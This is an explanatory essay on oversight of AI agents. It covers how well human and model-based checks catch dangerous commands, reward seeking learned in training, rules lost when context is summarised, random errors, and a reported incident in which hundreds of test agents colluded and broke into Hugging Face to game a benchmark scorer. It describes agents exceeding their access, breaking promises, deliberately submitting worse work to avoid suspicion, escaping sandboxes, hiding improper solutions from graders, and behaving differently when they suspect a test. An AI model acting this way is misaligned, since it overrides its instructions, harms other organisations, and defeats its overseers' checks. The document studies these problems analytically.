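*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automatic system proposes without properly checking it. The term dates from the 1990s, when psychologists studied how pilots relied on cockpit computers. Pilots in those studies had a few instruments to compare with the computer's advice, while an engineer today may have to judge dozens or hundreds of an AI agent's commands in a day while doing other work.

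Before changing the default, Anthropic tested how well people do this. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a normal permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

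The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been more careless than an engineer protecting her own company's database. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real engineers rejected three times as many such commands, they would still approve more than half.

When a company first starts granting an agent authority step by step, as the dental software company did, a cautious manager may keep requiring a person to approve every action. After a few weeks, that requirement may therefore provide little protection while still giving everyone the impression that somebody is checking.

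### 200,000 actions a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, for a total of 200,000. Ten reviewers who each read 400 actions a day would see 4,000 of them, or 2%. Each reviewer would have 72 seconds per action in an eight-hour day without breaks. At that rate, the company would need 500 reviewers to read everything.

How bad this is depends on what the reviewers are looking for. If they read a random 2% of actions, a fault that happens *k* times has a 1 − 0.98^*k* probability of appearing in their sample at least once. This passes 50% after 35 occurrences and 95% after 149. Reviewers will therefore see a bad habit that all the agents share within a day or two, but a mistake that happens only once has a 98% chance of going unread.

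The reviewers also have to recognise the fault when they see it. If they do so only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, the fault has to occur about 255 times before they have an even chance of catching it at least once.

Choosing which actions to read helps a great deal. If 0.8% of the 200,000 daily actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, ten people could read all 1,600 of them and still have time for 2,400 others. A company that oversees 2% of its agents' actions could in principle oversee every action it can't undo. But software would have to pick out those 1,600 first, because ten people can't sort through 200,000 actions a day.

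Some harm also comes from actions that look easy to undo. Anyone could have reset the dental company's alert threshold in seconds, but nobody knew it needed resetting, so the clinics lost appointments.

### Checking agents with other models

Claude Code's auto mode is one way to do this sorting. A separate model checks each action beforehand and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

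In one of Anthropic's own cases, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to finish the job by publishing the report on a public code-sharing site. This would have leaked the report, but the automatic check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with the testers, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions. It let through 116, while people let through 910, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get past the check as got past people. Growth in the use of agents could cancel out this improvement. Anthropic's own engineers increased their output of code eightfold in only about two years.

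Adding the testers' judgement to the check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers caught nearly 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only about 5% of those it missed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the same commands tend to get past both. A company that counts a person and a model as two independent safeguards may be overestimating its protection.

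Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The comparison is useful because it draws on ordinary work, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different jobs, and another model graded the sessions.

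The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. At first the check missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved it, it missed 7% of a set that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic points out that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate for everyday use. But the malicious case matters more for loss of control, because a misaligned agent that understood its reviewer could keep looking for an action that the check would miss.

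Models also review finished code. Anthropic examined past incidents on its chatbot's website and estimated that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Skilled engineers had written and missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the rest would still have reached users.

It is harder to know what happens when the reviewing model shares the agent's faults. If both models come from the same developer and were trained on similar data, both may treat a noisy alert as a nuisance and raising the threshold as a sensible fix. It is also hard to tell where a long series of actions is heading by checking them one at a time. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes.

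### AI as normal technology

The strongest case against steps 2 and 3 comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They consider AI important, in the same family as electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). They argue that adoption is slow, that firms have good reasons to keep control, and that people will increasingly work as supervisors of AI.

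The part about adoption relies on four stages, which Narayanan lists in his slides *AI as Normal Technology* as methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A new language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Adaptation, in which organisations rearrange themselves around the technology, is the slowest stage. Narayanan illustrates this with electric factories in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in July 2026. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity let them put machines wherever the work needed them, and to change training, hiring and labour law to match. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software.

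Firms also have reason to be careful, because capable agents can still be unreliable. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. A firm can rely on an agent for tasks it always completes correctly, but an agent that might fail at any task 30% of the time is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan says that for now an agent can be any two of general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes, but not all three. Companies that automated too hastily are facing costs and legal liability, for example when an agent deletes their data.

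Finally, he thinks people will still have plenty to do. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it, and AI is not reducing either task. He compares future professionals to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. If all this is right, agents will gain authority slowly and only where they have proved reliable, and oversight will grow because people will be paid to do it.

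One reply is that giving an agent permission is much easier than rebuilding a factory around electricity. Auto mode became the default for many new Claude Code sessions within weeks of an announcement, without customers having to reorganise anything. Johnston and colleagues suggest that agents may spread faster than electricity did because workers can easily try out new ways of working. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Yet fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's products, and about 17% of users with business accounts, had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Adoption across the economy is therefore still at an early stage, as Narayanan would expect.

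Critics also dispute the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it could differ from earlier technologies in other ways. For example, people never had to keep an electric motor from pursuing the wrong goal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to expect chief executives to leave most big decisions to AI. If executives do whatever the AI suggests, it's not clear in what sense they are in control.

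The claim about firms also assumes that a firm's interest in control determines what its employees do. According to Anthropic, engineers at the payroll company Gusto were tired of approving requests and were moving towards skipping the checks altogether. The company adopted auto mode to stop this. Its managers wanted to keep control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but they relied on another AI model to provide it.

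In the keynote, Narayanan warns against using agents as black boxes, which he thinks would lead people to give up control gradually. He also describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what skill they had. He thinks a future in which AI runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and that preventing it will take policy and politics. He calls himself cautiously optimistic but says the outcome he hopes for is not guaranteed. He therefore agrees with those who worry about gradual loss of control that people could lose authority in small steps. They disagree mainly about how much time there is to prevent it.

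The answer may differ between organisations. Narayanan's framework describes whole economies, and he says it holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. But the economy can adapt slowly while the companies that build AI delegate to it very quickly. In June 2026, Codex produced 16.5% of the text and code that individual users got from OpenAI's two main products. The share was 63.3% for business users and 99.8% for OpenAI's own employees.

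## Why would an agent trained to be useful do something else?

Step 4 requires only that some agents do things nobody intended, and some have. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, and Claude tried to put a company's report on a public website. The rest of the argument depends more on why agents do such things, because some causes are much more dangerous than others and they have different remedies.

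The dental company's agent raised an alert threshold when appointments stopped saving. It may have learned in training that it scores well when no alerts fire, whatever the reason. It may have lost an instruction to leave the alert settings alone partway through a long job. Or it may have made a random error that it wouldn't repeat if the company ran the same job ten more times. The settings file would look the same in all three cases.

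### How training rewards pleasing the grader

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score through actions the designers did not intend. *Reward seeking* means working out what will score well and acting on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, complains that people keep confusing the two. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It hacked its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might instead seek reward without hacking it. It might notice that it could rig the tests, expect a second grader to catch it, and write honest code. But it would have no reason to do so if it thought nobody was checking.

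Training can produce this habit without anyone rewarding it directly. A developer has a model attempt a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a scorer that checks only for completion rewards finishing the task even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop and ask.

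Suppose that in a share *q* of its attempts the model thinks about what the tests probably check, and writes its code to suit them. These attempts pass at a rate *r*₁ and the others at a rate *r*₀. If each round of training simply copies the attempts that passed, the odds of the habit change like this:

new odds = old odds × (*r*₁ / *r*₀), where odds = *q* / (1 − *q*)

If the habit starts in 1% of attempts and raises the pass rate from 60% to 90%, it will appear in more than half of attempts after 12 rounds. Real training adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time instead of copying whole attempts, but it also makes the habit more likely.

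The formula also shows why better tests may not remove the habit of thinking about the grader. If the tests were perfect, the model could pass only by doing the work properly, and thinking about the grader would not change its score. The ratio would then be 1, so the habit would stay as common as it was.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour and saw it learn to score well with its grader. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. It learned to state conclusions it had not established when they rewarded it for detecting behaviour they had planted. They largely fixed these problems by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including models with nothing planted in them.

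### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same things as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what a model believed about its grader.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

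The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might recognise the test and behave accordingly. They also needed two authorities that disagreed. In early trials, they took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership must support EU law.

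To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. The method correctly identified the favoured authority in most tests. It did worst on the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then studied four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. At first the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, came out about the same throughout, so the later models had probably not just become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear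 on two of the four main sets of tasks but mixed on the other two, one of which was the closest to ordinary programming.

The most worrying result, shown in the table, is how often the model broke a promise to a supervisor. It had to promise not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
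|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. The researchers found a similar pattern when the model had to choose whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

The late model was already breaking its promise slightly more than 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed that rate, but believing that the grader rewarded honesty cut it to 9%, even though the documents that taught it this also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The model could keep its promise and usually did when it thought the grader rewarded honesty, so anyone who saw only those results would have thought it was honest.

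Models that learn to cheat also seem to become more responsive to the grader in general. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its tests, the belief about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward seeking, but it doesn't show how common reward seeking is in the agents people use. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and these snapshots lacked the safety training that released models get. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or the effect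 may depend on details of OpenAI's training.

Newer models show signs of it too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes the model gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitting a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic also sampled attempts from Claude Opus 4.8's training and, in about 5% of them, detected signs inside the model that it was aware of a grader, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

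Meinke, an author of the o3 study, thinks that models now seek reward quite generally. He cites an incident in which models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems to try to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so he concludes that the models had learned to want the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* more cautiously treats reward seeking as one of several motives that would do equally well in training, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn that disobedience is rewarded.

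### More varied training

Training on a wider range of tasks may not fix this, even if it discourages bad habits that work on only some tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

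The earlier formula roughly shows why. Suppose a model can pass a task either by using a skill specific to that kind of task or by working out what the grader wants. Initially, it uses the specific skill in 10% of attempts and works out what the grader wants in 0.1%. Each approach multiplies the odds of success by the same amount, so each round of training that includes it makes it 1.5 times more common relative to everything else. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the specific skill is still 100 times more common than working out what the grader wants, because both have grown by the same factor.

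If the 20 rounds are spread over 20 kinds of task, each specific skill gets only one round, but the model can practise guessing what the grader wants in all of them. That habit ends up about 22 times more common than the specific skill, even though it started out much less common.

*Physics of RL*, a post that explores a toy model of this kind, finds that reward seeking can win from almost any starting point if training is varied enough. The rarer reward seeking is at first, the more variety it needs, and each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety.

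Useful skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also carry over to almost every task, and varied training should strengthen them too. The outcome probably depends on whether guessing the grader's wishes is easier to learn than doing each job properly. Developers can hardly avoid varied training, since they want agents that can handle all kinds of office work.

### Losing track of limits

An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in the text it is working from. A model can use only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context, and a long job produces more than fits. The software around the model therefore periodically replaces the earlier history with a summary. The summary usually records what the agent has done and what remains, but it can easily leave out that the agent must wait for someone's approval, because the account of the task makes sense without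 it.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent tested how much this matters. They ran five models in simulated versions of 16 kinds of office and technical work, including sorting email, issuing refunds and restoring databases. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish it within the rules. In some runs they removed the limits from the agent's summary, in some they made a forbidden action technically possible, and in some they added pressure such as a deadline.

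In the first 1,200 runs, which covered six kinds of work, agents never crossed a limit when they had no means to. When a forbidden action was possible, they took it in 9% of runs if the limits were still in view and 55% if they were not. Pressure had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% in runs where a forbidden action was possible and the limits were out of view.

The researchers then tried the other ten kinds of work, each time putting the agents under pressure and making a forbidden action available. Agents without the limits took the forbidden action in 62% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 30% to 92%. Agents that still had the limits never took it in 250 runs.

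Finally, Ying and colleagues tested whether summarising itself was the problem. Agents never crossed a limit when they had the full history or a summary that included the limits, but they did so 87% of the time when the summary left the limits out. This comparison covers only four kinds of work, all among those with the highest rates in the previous study, so 62% is a better guide to how often agents cross limits that have gone missing.

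In one case, the agent was preparing to restore an earlier version of a company's software after a fault. Its summary mentioned the fault and the version to restore, but not that it had to wait for the person in charge of releases. The agent restored the earlier version without waiting.

The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so their results don't show how often real summaries leave one out. But the risk should grow with the length of the task. If each summary had a 98% chance of keeping a particular limit, there would be only a 67% chance that the limit was kept through 20 successive summaries.

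Ying and colleagues count every such crossing as a loss of control, a much broader definition than the one Bengio and colleagues use. The company could still stop the agent, which isn't hiding anything and would presumably obey if someone reminded it of the rule.

This makes it the easiest of the three causes to fix. Developers can store the agent's limits separately and put them back in after every summary. They can also withhold access that the task doesn't need, which reduced crossings to zero in the experiment whether or not the agent remembered its limits. A company that widens an agent's access so that people don't have to answer its requests gives up this second protection, and may not notice until a summary leaves out a limit.

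Even so, in the first study agents crossed limits they could see in 28 of 300 runs. Forgetfulness can't explain those.

### Random errors

Some failures may have no purpose behind them at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of what models get wrong is consistent and how much varies from one attempt to the next. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

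Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *incoherence*.

Two agents can have the same benchmark score but different incoherence, which is the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose each agent attempts ten jobs many times and fails 20% of the attempts. The first always fails the same two jobs and always succeeds at the rest, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is zero. The second has a 20% chance of failing any job on any attempt. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its squared bias on each job is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 80%.

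Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions explain only part of this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger models became more coherent on easy tasks but often not on hard ones, where the trend was noisy.

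The researchers conclude that future AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would make the later steps of the argument less likely. An agent that takes an unnecessary permission at random has no plan to use it later, and if a check blocks it, it doesn't look for another way in. Agents making unrelated mistakes also won't all turn on their owners at once, as the agents do in Christiano's account of a takeover.

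Simple remedies such as majority voting also reduce random errors. If three copies of an agent each independently choose wrongly 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and with five copies about 6%. Voting does not help when the agent makes the same wrong choice every time.

Random failure can still do a lot of damage. The company with 1,000 agents in the previous section performed about 1,600 irreversible actions a day. If one in 10,000 of those actions were a random mistake, the company would make a mistake it couldn't undo about every six days.

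Reviewers who read only a sample are likely to miss one-off mistakes like these, but they soon notice a steady fault that appears regardless of who is looking. Reward seeking can be steady and still be harder to notice. If an agent behaves well whenever it expects someone to grade its work, the work people check will look better than the work they don't, and checking more of it may not reveal the difference.

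The incoherence results have a related problem. On the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues measured error by whether the code passed its tests, so a model that cheated successfully would count as having made no error. The study therefore shows that models' visible failures become more random as tasks get longer, but it cannot show the same for cheating. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important. The tasks they tested were also much shorter than the day-long jobs that agents now attempt.

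### Does training fix it?

Developers can train agents out of at least some of this behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

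Training can also encourage good behaviour directly. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic situations calling for traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements on other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model, which also became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker on the other models tested, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

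Penalising bad behaviour whenever a monitor detects it may only teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, as Christiano warned in 2023. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a separate set of its internal numbers, which they delete after training. This also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, though so far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

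A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is therefore most convincing if the model didn't know it was a test. Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

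Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios and misbehaves at a rate *b* when it does and *u* when it doesn't. The overall rate is then

*s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

With *s* at 96%, an overall rate of 3.1% could come from a model that misbehaves 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. It could also come from a model that never misbehaves when it suspects a test but does so 78% of the time when it doesn't.

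The 78% is an extreme limit, not an estimate. The two percentages come from different tests and different versions of the model, and considering that a situation might be a test is different from believing it. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, at 3.3%, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. That suggests suspicion is not the main reason for the low rates. The drop from 39% is therefore probably a real improvement, but the rate in ordinary use may not be 3.1%. Anthropic says the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

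If a model suspects it is being tested as often during ordinary work as during actual tests, it may behave equally well in both, at least until it comes across something no evaluator could plausibly have staged.

The method Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help here, because it changes a model's beliefs without telling the model that it is being tested. Anthropic could train one copy of Mythos 5.2 to believe that somebody inspects everything that happens in a certain sandbox and another to believe that nobody does, then run both copies in that sandbox. If both stayed near 3%, the improvement would be much more convincing.

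## Would cheating on tasks grow into seeking lasting power?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents worked on it together for days, against their instructions. The incident is mainly relevant to step 5 of the argument, in which some agents come to pursue lasting aims that need power. The agents took a lot of access that nobody had given them, but almost all of it was to pass a test. Researchers disagree about how far that is from seeking power for its own sake, or for some aim that lasts beyond the test.

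### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve hidden data called the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the flaw doesn't give an attacker enough access.

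OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission on a shared message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Some 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

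Most of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Within about four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that the scorer would check *how* each agent had obtained its flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make an improper solution look proper. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass, which made it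 seem at first that they were after the answers.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first evening and passed.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The table shows the main reasons that appeared in the agents' written reasoning, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
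|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model sorted the agents by main reason, and judged that this was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail.

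Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One reasoned that it should carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

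The agents still showed some scruples, though inconsistently. One agent thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and it asked the others for their consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied, even though both were using a hacked computer at the time. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title as the full report, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tried to hide what they had done, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer.

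### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions and on a period that ended on 13 July. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they went on to compromise OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. The agreement left out both activities. It also left out the three questions that matter most for judging step 5: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

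The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did most of the reading, although it was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the other, main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

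### Three readings of the same events

Cotra gives the most alarmed of the three readings in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. She thinks the agents' motives were significantly closer to those of an AI takeover than anything researchers had seen six months earlier. Earlier cheating, such as editing the tests an agent's code had to pass, typically took a few minutes, and the most ambitious cases METR knew of took hours. These agents kept up research projects for days and seemed willing to continue for weeks. They also collected resources, such as better internet access, without knowing how they would use them, because the resources might help what the agents called the collective.

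She was most struck that some agents risked failing their own task to help others. Some experiments produced a result only after the agent running them had handed in its work, so it could never benefit from what it found. Other experiments could make the agent's task impossible to finish. One agent with much of its budget left noted that going ahead would help the team but forfeit its own chance to complete the task. After some pressure from other agents, it decided the sacrifice was rational.

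That agent also believed that it had almost no chance of passing. Agents that had already seen an improperly obtained flag expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next, and they described themselves as "poisoned". This makes a large difference to how much altruism the sacrifices show. Suppose an agent thinks it has a chance *q* of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of *n* other agents by *d* each. If it cares about another agent's success *w* times as much as its own, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

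*w* × *n* × *d* > *q*

Suppose an agent could give up its own chance of passing to run an experiment that would raise 300 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. An agent with a 2% chance should run it even if it values another's success at a hundredth of its own, since 0.01 × 300 × 0.01 is 0.03, which is more than 0.02. An agent with a 50% chance should run it only if it values another's success at more than 0.17 times its own. Most of the sacrifices the investigators describe look like the first case. The agent that invented one series of experiments agreed to run a more complicated one itself, then backed out because the risk to its own task seemed too high for what the others would learn. Cotra accepts that the altruism had such limits. But agents also gave away discoveries they had worked for, and the investigators did not see them leave the shared work to others while looking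 after their own tasks. Cotra's reading explains this behavior better than the other two.

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has a simpler explanation. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he told the Associated Press in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), published by ABC News. In his view, the agents communicated because training had rewarded it, and very lax security let them do the rest.

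Much of OpenAI's account supports him. The company trains agents to work together on a task using an official tool, and it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. In a training run that contributed to the main model, serious cases of such communication became more frequent as training went on. The agents also probed their surroundings more often for hidden files and weak points, and training then reinforced the probing. This explains why agents joined in so eagerly when they came across the message board.

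Misra's point explains the plan less well. Cotra, like Meinke, points out that training could not have rewarded the whole scheme directly. She thinks training gave the agents a liking for certain moves and a general ability to plan, which they combined into something new. The agents did what training had rewarded, but they also disobeyed their instructions, which said to use only the intended flaw. Misra's point is also less reassuring than it sounds, because step 5 already assumes that agents get their unwanted aims from training.

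Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, sees the attack as an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. The facts partly support him. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers, and the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how important this was.

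OpenAI later ran the benchmark with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. A drop of that size would reduce 700 attackers to about seven.

Negligence explains why the attack got so far, but not why hundreds of agents tried it. An ordinary accounting program doesn't break into another company, even if its owner neglects its security for years. Guerrero-Saade's reading is mostly about OpenAI, so someone could accept all of it and still agree with Cotra about the agents.

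Some researchers also object to the term "rogue AI", telling the Associated Press that it wrongly treats agents as people when they were carrying out human instructions. Cotra replies that models learn concepts such as sacrifice from human writing, and that reinforcement learning is meant to produce software that pursues goals creatively. It is accurate to say that the agents "wanted" to know about the scorer if this means only that their written reasoning stated that purpose and their actions fitted it. The word doesn't imply that they felt anything or that they would have the same goal later.

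Evidence from before the incident agrees with the table of motives. In June 2026, METR reported that agents routinely overreached or deceived to get through hard tasks, but that it knew of no egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack was an extreme case of this overreach, in which the agents gained power over other people's systems in order to get a passing score.

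### Why power helps with most goals

The general argument for step 5 is much older than these agents. Researchers call it *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful, such as money, computing power and staying switched on.

Suppose a situation could turn out in ten ways. An agent's current permissions let it bring about only one of them, but with an administrator's login it could choose any of the ten. If its preferences among the ten are random, the outcome it can already reach will be its favourite only 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it would do better with the login, whichever outcome it prefers. Alex Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

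The model ignores the risk of trying. Call the best outcome the agent could get with more power 1, and what it can get by permitted means *v*. If a bid for power succeeds with probability *s* and leaves the agent with nothing when it fails, the bid is worth making only when

*s* > *v*

An agent that can get 95% of what it wants by doing its job properly should not make the attempt unless it is more than 95% sure of success. Most agents with reasonable tasks are in roughly this position. But if the task is impossible, the agent gets nothing by doing its job properly, so any chance of success is worth taking. This fits what happened in July, when nearly all the tasks that agents discussed had never been solved by any model. It also suggests a fairly easy remedy: give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification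 in such cases.

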